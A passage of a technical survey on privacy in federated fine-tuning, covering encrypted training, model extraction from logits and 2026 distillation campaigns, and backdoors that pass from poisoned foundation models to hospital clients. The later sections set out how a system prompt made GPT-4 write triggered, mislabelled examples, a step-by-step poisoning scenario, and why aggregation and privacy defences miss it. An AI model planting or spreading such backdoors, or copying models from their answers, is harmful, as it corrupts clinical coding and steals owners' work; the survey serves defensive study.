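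Each party has to trust the dealer not to collude with the other. If the dealer in the earlier example told the hospital that the second random number was 2, the hospital could add it to the revealed difference, 6, and get the adapter weight, 8. The security proof also assumes that both parties follow the protocol.

VeilTune does not limit what the provider can learn from the final adapter. As in offsite-tuning, the provider can compare the weights before and after training, and with only 32 examples, membership inference is a serious risk. Xie and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the finished adapter. They also did not test whether the provider, which can choose the adapter's starting values, could pick values that make the adapter record more about the hospital's notes. Running DP-SGD under MPC would limit what the adapter reveals.

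The hospital's attack also becomes possible again once it starts using the adapter, because it can use every prediction it receives to train a copy.

### Adding up encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption is most practical when the server only has to add encrypted values. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses it for federated averaging, with a key that the clients share and the server does not have. Unlike in ordinary secure aggregation, the server never sees the combined model and does not have to remove masks left by clients that drop out. By default, the server can still read the averaging weights, which show each hospital's share of the notes.

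The weak point is that the hospitals share a key, so a server that colludes with one of them can decrypt every other hospital's update. With secure aggregation, a server colluding with one of ten hospitals could recover only the sum of the other nine updates. FedML-HE also has a version that splits the key so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt.

Encrypting every model parameter typically increases computation and communication about 15-fold. FedML-HE reduces this overhead by encrypting only the most sensitive parameters. Each client measures how much each parameter's gradient changes when the correct answer changes. The server combines these measurements under encryption, and the clients encrypt the highest-ranked share of parameters. This reduced the overhead about 10-fold for the image model ResNet-50 and up to 40-fold for BERT.

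Encrypting only part of each update weakens the guarantee, because the server can read the rest. FedML-HE chooses what to encrypt using a rule of thumb for which parameters leak most, and DAGER, published a year later, exploits a different property. DAGER can test for tokens if it has enough complete columns from an attention layer's gradient, so the server could recover the tokens if those columns were left unencrypted. FedML-HE also doesn't protect the provider's weights, because every hospital holds the full model.

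### Fine-tuning on encrypted notes

A server can also run the training itself on encrypted data. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the client holds the key and sends encrypted embeddings to the server, which computes predictions, gradients and new LoRA weights without decrypting anything. The finished LoRA weights stay on the server, encrypted under the client's key, so the provider can run the adapter for the client but cannot read it.

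Each multiplication uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity. After nine multiplications in this system, the server has to refresh the number by bootstrapping, a procedure that takes more than 100 times as long as a multiplication. Multiplying two encrypted matrices also takes almost five times as long as multiplying an encrypted matrix by a readable one. LoRA helps because the large base matrices stay readable to the server, and only LoRA's two thin matrices need encryption.

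Rho and colleagues also replaced softmax, which requires finding a maximum and dividing. Their attention weight for tokens $i$ and $j$ depends on the distance between two vectors, the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q_i - k_j \rVert^2}{2\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the embedding size. This function took 1.4 seconds under encryption, and softmax took 9.0.

Even so, they could train only a BERT-style model with two blocks. On eight graphics cards, one pass over the training data took 7.1 hours for MRPC, a small paraphrase task, and 202 hours for QNLI, a question-answering task. The average score across six tasks was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning without encryption.

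In November, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the same design faster with *FELID*. They pack numbers from several texts into one encrypted block, which avoids many of the slow operations that move numbers within a block. They also compute activation functions during bootstrapping instead of separately. They report an eightfold speed-up on an H200, a data-centre GPU, where a batch of 16 texts took 651 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for their reproduction of the older method.

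That comparison isolates the effect of the new algorithms, but the practical progress is smaller. Rho and colleagues reported 61 seconds for a training step on one text, using a proprietary encryption library and a consumer graphics card. The new system takes 41 seconds per text on a much more powerful chip, and bootstrapping still takes about 60% of that time. The model still has only two blocks, while LLaMA-2 7B has 32 much wider ones.

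With this design, the hospital can send its encrypted notes and disconnect, which is a clear advantage over VeilTune, where both parties must stay online for hours. The provider benefits less because it ends up with an adapter it can't read. Rho and colleagues also state that their method does not stop a client from using the model's answers to steal its weights.

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft et al., 2025) handles a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, by encrypting only part of the computation. The client keeps the LoRA weights and computes everything except the multiplications by the base model's large matrices. For those, it sends encrypted activations to the server and decrypts the results. With a laptop GPU on the server side, one training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds, or 216 seconds per token. At that rate, a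 step on a 512-token note would take about 31 hours, although several servers could share the work.

This split is safe only because the base weights are public. The client decrypts the product of each matrix and an input it chose. If it sends (1, 0, 0, …), it gets back the matrix's first column. With 2,048 such inputs, it could copy a whole 2,048-column matrix, apart from rounding errors, so a provider with a proprietary model could not use this protocol.

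### FuSeFL: splitting the model between two clients

*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) addresses the case where many hospitals train a model that none of them is allowed to see. The system groups the hospitals in pairs and splits the model into two shares, one for each member of a pair. The two hospitals split their data into shares in the same way and train the model together under MPC. They then send shares of the updated model to two servers, which combine the updates from all pairs while they are still split into shares.

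In the earlier system AriaNN-FL, the server has to train with every client. FuSeFL moves that work to pairs of clients that train in parallel. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini report training up to 13 times as fast, with about half the memory use on the server. They compared its accuracy with AriaNN-FL's on recognizing handwritten digits, a much easier task for MPC than training a language model.

Secrecy depends on paired clients not colluding. Two hospitals that combined their shares would have the complete model and each other's data. To prevent this, one of the aggregation servers assigns the pairs, changes them every round and passes on all messages, so that neither client knows its partner. Both clients have to trust that server, which must not collude with the other aggregation server. If the provider ran the server that assigns the pairs, the hospitals would again have to trust the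 provider with their notes. Anonymity is also a less convincing safeguard among ten hospitals that know one another than among thousands of phones.

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini assume that all clients are semi-honest, and they leave poisoning attacks to future work. As with secure aggregation, the servers cannot inspect an individual client's contribution.

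## Copying a model from the answers it gives

The hospital can copy a provider's adapter from its predictions, even if the adapter was trained under encryption. This attack, called model extraction, requires no access to weights, updates or activations. Some federated designs exchange only answers, such as logits or generated text. These designs avoid the leaks that updates and emulators cause, but the answers still contain the knowledge that someone copying the model wants.

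In the running example, the hospital can copy the provider's language model from the model's answers, and the provider can copy the hospital's coding model from the logits the hospital contributes to training.

### Federated distillation

In federated distillation, several parties run their models on the same public examples, exchange the logits and use them as training targets. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, describe a typical round. Each client trains its model on its own labelled data, computes logits for the public examples and sends them to the server. The server averages the logits and returns the averages. Each client then trains on the public examples, with the averages as its target. One loss for client $k$ covers both kinds of training:

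$$\mathcal{L}_k = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} \text{CE}\big(y,\, q_k(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x \in D_{\text{pub}}} \text{CE}\big(\bar q(x),\, q_k(x)\big).$$

Here $D_k$ is the client's private data and $D_{\text{pub}}$ is the set of public examples. The class probabilities are $q_k(x)$ from the client's model and $\bar q(x)$ from the averaged logits. For a given target, the cross-entropy CE is lowest when the model's probabilities match that target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the client learns from the other clients.

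Suppose three hospitals score a public note for pneumonia and heart failure, and their logits are (4, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 1). The average is (2, 1), which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. The third hospital's model had 27% and 73%, so training moves it towards pneumonia.

The method works for models with different architectures because any model's list of logits has one entry per class. For example, a small classifier's scores for a set of diagnostic codes can be averaged with a large language model's, even though their weights cannot be averaged. Combining logits is harder with language models because two of them may split text into different tokens. In FedMKT, a 2024 system, a server's large language model and the clients' smaller ones learn from each other's logits. The system handles the difference in tokens by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token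 in the other.

The hospital sends out no updates, so the provider cannot apply gradient inversion directly. But Wan and colleagues point out that a server could copy the hospital's model and then use the copy for other attacks, such as membership inference.

### AdaMSA: copying a client's model during training

Wan and colleagues' attack, AdaMSA, copies a client's model from its answers. The attacker is a semi-honest server that has the public examples and the logits the client sends in each round. It has no access to the client's data, weights or model architecture, and it cannot choose the public examples.

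A simple extraction attack would train a copy on the logits from the last round. AdaMSA uses a weighted average of the last four rounds, in which later rounds count for more. If $p^t$ is the client's logits in round $t$, the target in round $T$ is

$$\hat p^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-3}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\, p^{t},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the four round numbers. In round 10, the weights are 7/34, 8/34, 9/34 and 10/34. The client's model changes a little between rounds, so averaging combines several slightly different opinions about each example.

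Wan and colleagues tested only small image classifiers. In one setting, ten clients held 10,000 images of house numbers between them and exchanged logits for 30 rounds. The table gives the accuracy of one client's model and the server's copy of it on other images of house numbers.

| Protection | Client's model | Server's copy |
|---|---|---|
| None (public examples are also house numbers) | 71.1% | 71.3% |
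| Unrelated photographs as public examples | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| A single exchange of logits | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Gaussian noise on the logits | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Laplace noise on the logits | 65.2% | 67.6% |

Every protection made the client's model worse, and none left it even one percentage point ahead of the copy. With Laplace noise, the copy was better than the original, perhaps because averaging over rounds removed some of the noise. The attack also works without averaging, since a copy trained only on the last round's logits reached 68.8% when no protection was used.

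The results were similar when the clients had different mixtures of digits and when the client used a larger network than the server. However, Wan and colleagues did not measure how often the copy and the original agreed, and two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

Wan and colleagues propose a defence, FedLP, that adds random noise to the logit of a single class. The client tries each class, using its own model as a stand-in for the copy, and picks the one where noise would most disturb the copy's training. They report a better trade-off than with ordinary noise. But in the house-number setting, FedLP reduced the copy's accuracy to 61% and the client's own by 12 percentage points, to about 59%, so the copy was still at least as accurate as the model it was taken from.

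The noise may also be easy to remove. In each round, FedLP adds the same random number to a given class's logit for every public example. A server that knew this would need to estimate only one number per class each round, for instance by comparing the class's average logit with its average in earlier rounds. Wan and colleagues did not test such a server.

Secure aggregation is another option, since the server needs only the average of the logits. It would hide what distinguishes one hospital's model from the others. The server could still train its own model on the average, as the clients do.

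### Recovering a model's last layer from its logits

Logits can reveal some of a model's weights as well as its behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial language models through their public interfaces. This layer multiplies the final hidden representation, a list of $h$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, so the logits can vary in only $h$ independent ways.

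Suppose $h$ is 2, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with the hidden representation (3, 1) produces the logits (3, 1, 4, 5), and one with (1, 2) produces (1, 2, 3, 0). A third prompt produces (5, 0, 5, 10), which is twice the first list minus the second. Every other prompt the attacker sends also produces a weighted sum of the first two lists, which shows that $h$ is 2.

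The first two lists also reveal $W$, except for one small unknown. Side by side, they form a matrix with four rows and two columns, which equals $W$ multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot resolve this last uncertainty from the logits of a standard language model.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues counted only the directions in which the lists varied noticeably. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped growing at the model's true width of 2,048.

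Commercial interfaces reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which could bring other tokens into that group. Carlini and colleagues used this to reconstruct complete lists of logits. They extracted the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

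OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Because the attack combined reported probabilities with biases, a provider can restrict either one or stop users from combining them. Hiding the probabilities alone may not be enough, since Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack that needs only biases.

The attack reaches only a model's last layer, which holds about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B. However, federated distillation between language models can allow the easiest version of the attack, in which the attacker sees every logit. Carlini and colleagues treated this version as a warm-up because they knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. Each position in a text produces its own list of logits, so nine public texts of 512 tokens would provide enough lists to attack a model with a width of 4,096. Sending only the few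 highest logits at each position would prevent this version of the attack.

### Copying an adapter when the base model is public

A victim model is easier to copy when it started from a public foundation model, because the copier can start from the same one. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested this on image classifiers with 5,000 queries that returned only labels. A copy built on the large vision model ViT-L/16 agreed with its victim on 94% of test images when the victim also used ViT-L/16, and on 73% when the victim used ResNet-18, an older and smaller network. Part of this difference is because the ResNet-18 victim was only 81% accurate, and the copy did not repeat all of its mistakes.

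Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, copied LoRA adapters for image classifiers without any of the owner's data. Their attacker needs only the names of the classes. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, an image generator turns them into pictures, and the attacker trains a new adapter on the victim model's answers to them. In a more selective version, the attacker queries the victim model only on pictures where the copy has low confidence or predicts a class other than the intended one.

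After 10,000 queries, the best copy had 96.6% of its victim's accuracy (82.6% against 85.5%, on photographs of indoor scenes). When the attacker had to use a different base model, the best result was 76.1%, although the abstract suggests that the 96.6% figure holds in that case too. Returning only labels did not stop the attack, but it lowered one copy's accuracy on bird species from 75% to 67%.

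Neither paper tested language models. Still, a provider that offers an adapter for diagnostic codes is in a similar position, because the list of codes is public and a language model could write artificial notes for each code.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese companies of copying models on a much larger scale. The accusations concerned commercial services that answer customers' queries, not federated training.

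Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the main targets were coding, the use of software tools and reasoning over many steps. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can be used to train another model.

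Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It reports that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched that company's published product plans. The announcement describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports.

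Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo from April that made a similar accusation. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also allege that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the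 list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task before it answers. OpenAI first observed the activity in early July and linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Demand has apparently continued, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* describes Chinese laboratories as a growing group of customers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September.

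Anyone with access to a model's answers can train on them, including participants in federated training. A hospital would not need fraudulent accounts to get the answers, because federated distillation exists so that participants can train on them. It would run the same calculation whether it wanted to improve its own coding model or build a product to sell.

The hospital's copy would be narrower than what the Chinese companies allegedly sought. A model trained on answers about discharge notes learns to handle discharge notes and little else. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a near-perfect copy on a different base model. The copy matched the victim model more closely on the victim's own kind of images than on others.

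### Coarser answers, noise and rate limits

A provider can put less information into each answer. A full list of logits for 32,000 tokens takes 64 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while one label out of 1,000 diagnostic codes carries at most about 10 bits. Smaller reductions may not help. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of adapted models with those of the public base model to infer what kind of adapter the owner had used. Rounding the logits to two decimal places or returning only the highest logits did not reduce this leak.

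When the model returned only labels, their method did no better than guessing. Returning only labels hides how the owner built the adapter, but it doesn't hide what the adapter does, as the experiments with image classifiers show. In federated distillation, the hospital also learns less from coarser answers.

Noise has the same drawback, and a careful attacker can work around some of the noise. Wang and colleagues trained two adapters that were both accurate but gave different probabilities, and answered each query with one of them at random. In a test on bird species with the same base model, this reduced the copy's accuracy by 23 percentage points for their simpler attack, but by less than 10 for the more selective version.

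Rate limits help against attacks that need millions of answers, but they help less against the attacks on image classifiers, which needed 5,000 to 10,000. A hospital that codes 200 notes a day would collect 10,000 answers in 50 days of normal work, so a limit strict enough to prevent copying would also stop the hospital from using the service.

### Testing defences against several attacks

Most defences have looked effective against the attack their designers chose. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares ten defences under the same conditions, using language models that return only text. A 7-billion-parameter model learned from 1,000 answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains on the answers to a fixed set of questions. Another, QEDKS, generates more questions from templates and follow-ups.

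| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries | Two detectors recognised QEDKS, but SeqKD's questions looked much like ordinary use |
| Altering answers so that they make worse training data | One method, Trace Rewriting, weakened copies fairly consistently but only modestly; the effect of two others depended on the attack |
| Watermarks that a copy should inherit | The signal often did not survive the copy's training |
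| Comparing a suspect model's behaviour with the original's | Copies did not consistently score higher than unrelated models |

The benchmark may not show how these defences would perform against a larger campaign. In separate tests with another pair of models, the accuracy of SeqKD's copy hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 queries. This suggests that the small model owed most of its accuracy to its earlier training, which would leave little accuracy for a defence to remove.

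The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting suspicious use, sharing information about it between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altering answers could be dangerous for a hospital. Anthropic lists high volume in a narrow area and very repetitive prompts among the signs of distillation, and a hospital that sends thousands of discharge notes with the same instructions fits both. If the hospital were wrongly flagged, it could receive subtly wrong diagnostic codes. Openly refusing a suspicious request would be safer.

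### Watermarks and provenance tests

A watermark in generated text is a slight statistical pattern that the model's owner can test for. If a copy learns the pattern along with the answers, the owner can find it in the copy's output. In Liu and colleagues' tests of three watermarks, one often left no signal, another gave its clearest signal under QEDKS, and the third's score sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers before training weakened the third watermark further but also made the copies worse.

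A provenance test looks for a stolen model without planting anything in it. Yao and colleagues tested whether an owner could recognise a private adapter behind another service by how the service's outputs differ from those of the public base model. Given one pair of outputs from the same adapter and one pair from two separately trained adapters, the test scored the same-adapter pair higher 94% of the time. At a setting that caught 95% of true matches, it wrongly matched 10% of the pairs from different adapters. An owner who checked 20 innocent services could expect about two false matches.

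The result comes from only five services. The test also requires the exact base model and detailed outputs, which a thief has no reason to provide. It is better suited to finding a stolen file than an imitation, because Yao and colleagues trained it to treat separately trained adapters as different. A copy trained on a model's answers is a separately trained adapter.

### Why encryption does not help, and what contracts can do

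Encryption and trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not prevent model extraction, because they keep data from unintended recipients and the attacker is an intended one. Even if the provider runs its model inside a TEE or on an encrypted note, the hospital must still receive a readable diagnostic code, and it can train a model on that code. Similarly, OpenAI says the operators in its case manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

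A TEE can help during training if it keeps the logits inside and releases only the finished models, but those models still give answers when someone uses them. Encrypting the hospital's queries can make extraction harder to detect, because the provider can count the queries but cannot tell whether they are real notes or artificial ones.

Much of the protection therefore has to come from contracts. A contract can forbid the hospital from training competing models on the answers and give the provider the right to inspect models trained in the federation. Anthropic's terms of service did not prevent the use it alleges, although they prohibited it. But a hospital that signs under its own name and depends on the service has more to lose than someone using a fraudulent account. The provider would still need proof, such as query logs, because the provenance tests are too unreliable to support an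 accusation on their own.

The hospital needs the same protection from the provider. If the provider copied the hospital's coding model from the logits it received, the copying would happen entirely on the provider's computers, and the hospital would see no unusual queries.

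## Backdoors that pass from a foundation model to the clients

Training on another model's answers also puts the party doing the learning at risk. If the provider's foundation model produces bad examples, the hospital's coding model may learn hidden behaviour from them. This threatens the integrity of the hospital's model, meaning its ability to assign the right code to every note. The attacker could be the provider, whoever supplied the provider's base model, or an intruder who can edit the model's instructions. None of them needs to see the hospital's notes or updates.

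### How a triggered example reaches a client

In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined a setup in which the server has a large model generate artificial training examples, trains a small model on them, and sends that model to the clients as a starting point. They used GPT-4 for text and DALL-E for images. To simulate a compromised model, they gave GPT-4 a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) telling it to add a trigger to some examples and label them wrongly. The trigger was a meaningless token in film reviews, an unrelated sentence in news articles, and a tennis ball in pictures of dogs.

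In the running example, the attack would work like this:

1. The provider asks its language model for 10,000 artificial discharge notes with diagnostic codes.
2. Because of the altered instructions, the model ends some of the pneumonia notes with an unusual phrase and gives them the code for asthma.
3. The provider trains a small coding model on all the notes. The model learns to code ordinary notes correctly, but also learns to answer "asthma" when it sees the phrase.
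4. The hospitals train this model further on their own notes. None of these notes contains the phrase, so they never show the model that the rule is false.
5. Someone adds the phrase to a real pneumonia note, and the hospital's model codes it as asthma.

### Same and mixed architectures

In this first experiment, all clients had the same architecture, so the server could average their weights. The experiment used the synthetic data only once, before the first round. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) studies clients with different architectures. These clients use federated distillation with the synthetic data as the public examples, so in every round they reuse the examples that contain the trigger.

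Repeated distillation can strengthen a backdoor that local training has weakened. Suppose that after local training, three hospitals' models give the wrong code for a note containing the trigger with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%. If the server averages these probabilities, the target for the next round of distillation is 70%. Training on the third hospital's notes had weakened the backdoor in its model, but distillation toward the 70% target strengthens it again.

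Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, combined the two methods. The server averages the weights of clients that share an architecture, then trains each averaged model on the synthetic data with the loss

$$0.2\,\text{CE}\big(y,\, q(x)\big) + 0.8\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x),\, \bar q(x)\big).$$

Here $q(x)$ denotes the averaged model's class probabilities, $\bar q(x)$ denotes the class probabilities computed from the clients' averaged logits, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between them. For a triggered example, both terms train the averaged model to predict the wrong class, because the label $y$ is wrong and $\bar q(x)$ favours the same class, since every client started with the backdoor.

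### How well the attack worked

All three papers used 10,000 synthetic examples per task and 50 rounds of training. The poisoning rate was 20%, which the two later papers define as the share of examples in each class other than the attacker's target class that contain the trigger. The clients' models were ResNet-18 and DistilBERT, a small language model. The table gives results for clients with similar data. Attack success is the share of triggered test examples that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The first five rows come from the first paper and the last three from the 2024 paper.

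| Task and clients | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, poisoned synthetic data | Attack success, no attack | Attack success, one malicious client | Attack success, poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), 100 clients | 89.9% | 89.3% | 22.3% | 65.8% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2), 10 clients | 90.7% | 90.3% | 42.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| News articles (AG News), 100 clients | 91.7% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 93.8% |
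| News articles (AG News), 10 clients | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Images (CIFAR-10), 100 clients | 69.0% | 65.2% | 8.1% | 6.0% | 74.4% |
| Images (CIFAR-10), 100 clients | 66.3% | 63.9% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| Images (CIFAR-10), 10 clients | 81.6% | 81.7% | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| Images (CIFAR-10), 10 clients, mixed architectures | 80.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% | 33.0% | 93.8% |

Accuracy on clean inputs changed little, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. The results for film reviews overstate the backdoor's effect, because even models without it put 22% to 42% of the triggered reviews in the attacker's class.

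With 100 clients, only 10 or 15 take part in each round, so a single malicious client has little influence, while a poisoned starting model reaches everyone. A group of hospitals is better compared to the setting with ten clients, where an attack by one malicious client worked about as well on text as poisoning the synthetic data. But an attacker who poisons the synthetic data doesn't have to control a hospital or take part in training.

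The 2023 results for mixed architectures were less consistent. With five clients and uneven data, attack success on news articles was only 20%, compared with 42% when the attack came from a malicious client. On images it was 87%, but clean accuracy fell by almost five points. The architectures were not very different, since each client only added one to three layers to the same basic model. Even when only 5% of the examples contained the trigger, attack success on images was about 75%.

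The papers report different results for how long a backdoor lasts when only the initial weights are poisoned. In the first paper, it survived 50 rounds of honest training, but in a 2024 test on images, attack success fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the clients' clean data, but the server in that test also trained on clean synthetic data in every round, unlike the server in the first paper. When only the distillation data was poisoned, attack success took 40 rounds to exceed 80%. The backdoor therefore persists more reliably if the server keeps using the poisoned data.

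### Why aggregation rules find little to catch

Many defences against malicious clients limit or reject unusual updates, so they can miss a backdoor that was already in the foundation model. Suppose the backdoor changed the initial weights from $w$ to $w + b$. An honest hospital trains these weights on its notes and returns $w + b + u$. Its update is the difference between the weights it returned and those it received, which is $u$. The backdoor $b$ cancels out, so the defence checks only ordinary updates from clean data.

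Krum, for example, selects the client whose update looks most reliable, but here every client's model has the same backdoor. The table shows how Krum and three other defences performed with ten clients. The ranges for news articles cover four settings, and the image results are for clients with similar data and the same architecture.

| Defence | News: attack success | News: accuracy lost (points) | Images: attack success | Images: accuracy lost (points) |
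|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71–79% | – | 94% | – |
| Limit on update size | 67–79% | 1–2 | 72% | 3 |
| Limit plus random noise (DP) | 39–51% | 9–17 | 80% | 15 |
| Krum | 64–76% | 0–7 | 93% | 2 |
| Pruning after training | 38–71% | 0–2 | 85% | 1 |

Li and colleagues call pruning the most effective defence on text, although noise reduced attack success further in three of the four settings. However, the loss of accuracy would make noise hard to justify.

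### Why privacy protections do not remove the flaw

The triggered examples do not come from a client, so differential privacy for the clients' data does not cover them. The server could train on the synthetic data with DP-SGD, but a 20% poisoning rate on the four-class news task means 1,500 triggered examples, so a guarantee of $\epsilon$ for one example weakens to $1{,}500\epsilon$ for all of them together (when $\delta = 0$).

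Secure aggregation does not help against these backdoors, because the backdoor is in the foundation model rather than in the clients' updates. Homomorphic encryption does not help either, because it does not change what the model computes. A backdoored model assigns the same wrong code to a note whether or not the note is encrypted.

With a trusted execution environment, attestation can show that nobody has swapped a weights file that the hospital has already examined. A backdoored file also has a valid fingerprint, so attestation does not show that the weights are clean.

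### How far the results apply to models that write text

The clients' models in these experiments were all classifiers. A backdoor in a generative model has to make the model produce suitable text, and it does not automatically spread through synthetic data. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary backdoors put the attacker's content in less than 0.5% of its synthetic examples. People who generate training data rarely include the trigger in their requests, so they rarely activate the hidden behaviour.

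The experiments with GPT-4 are limited evidence about backdoors in a model's weights, because the prompt told the model to write poisoned examples while the weights remained clean. A backdoor in the weights would usually have stayed hidden. But Liang and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads, by placing the unwanted content inside otherwise normal training answers. The content then appeared in 22% to 79% of the synthetic examples.

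Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, tested a different attack on generative models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A malicious server recovers words from the clients' updates, has another language model turn them into realistic questions and answers, and fine-tunes the final model on these before sending it out. In one test, the backdoor made a medical model recommend a particular clinic when the user asked for a clinic. It worked on 95% of triggered questions, while the quality of answers to ordinary questions, as scored by another language model, fell only from 7.7 to 7.4 out of 10.

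The attack was easier to notice when it used examples that a language model wrote from a general description of the task instead of the clients' updates. The backdoor still worked 93% of the time, but the quality of ordinary answers fell to 4.7. Secure aggregation did not help, because the combined updates revealed enough about the data. Adding even the small amount of noise that training could tolerate reduced quality to 3.7 and did not stop the backdoor from working.

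The backdoor was also easier to remove than those in the text classifiers. After 100 further training steps on a client's own data, with five question-answer pairs per step, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the trigger was an ordinary request instead of a rare word. A hospital could therefore reduce this risk by briefly fine-tuning the model it receives before using it.

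Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, though. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. Researchers have tested these only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. The survey also found that backdoors made by directly editing a few weights worked on older models but were less effective on recent ones.

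### Provenance and screening

A provenance record lists where a model came from and what happened to it afterwards. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that language models, like other complex software, need end-to-end integrity protection. For synthetic notes, the record should include the system prompt and the generated dataset as well as the foundation model's fingerprint, because a record of the weights alone would not have revealed the attack on GPT-4. Provenance can expose later tampering and help trace which hospitals received bad data, but it cannot show that the original developer's training data was clean.

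The hospital or provider can also screen the synthetic data, which none of the seven defences in the 2024 paper did. To find wrong labels, a classifier trained only on real notes could label the synthetic ones, and a person could review any note where its label differs from the one supplied. This check would not catch an advertisement inserted into a correct answer.

Automatic screening for odd text is less reliable. Liang and colleagues checked for sudden changes in how predictable each word was. This check caught 87% of poisoned examples when the attacker inserted the content at random points, but only 29% when the attacker chose the position carefully and added connecting text. It also flagged 14% of clean examples. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested general security scanners on triggered prompts. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts with look-alike characters, but the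 scanners missed almost all triggers made of ordinary words.

### Fine-pruning and trigger search

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, since a backdoor may depend on them. It then trains the model a little more. The 2024 experiments tested only the pruning step, with a fifth of the neurons removed. Further training might have helped, as it did for Zhu and colleagues.

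It is harder to know what to remove from a language model to disable a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, so removing them would not necessarily have stopped it. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

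Trigger search tries to find the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so Microsoft's scanner has the model generate text, looks for recurring fragments, and tests which of them affect the model's attention and output in suspicious ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

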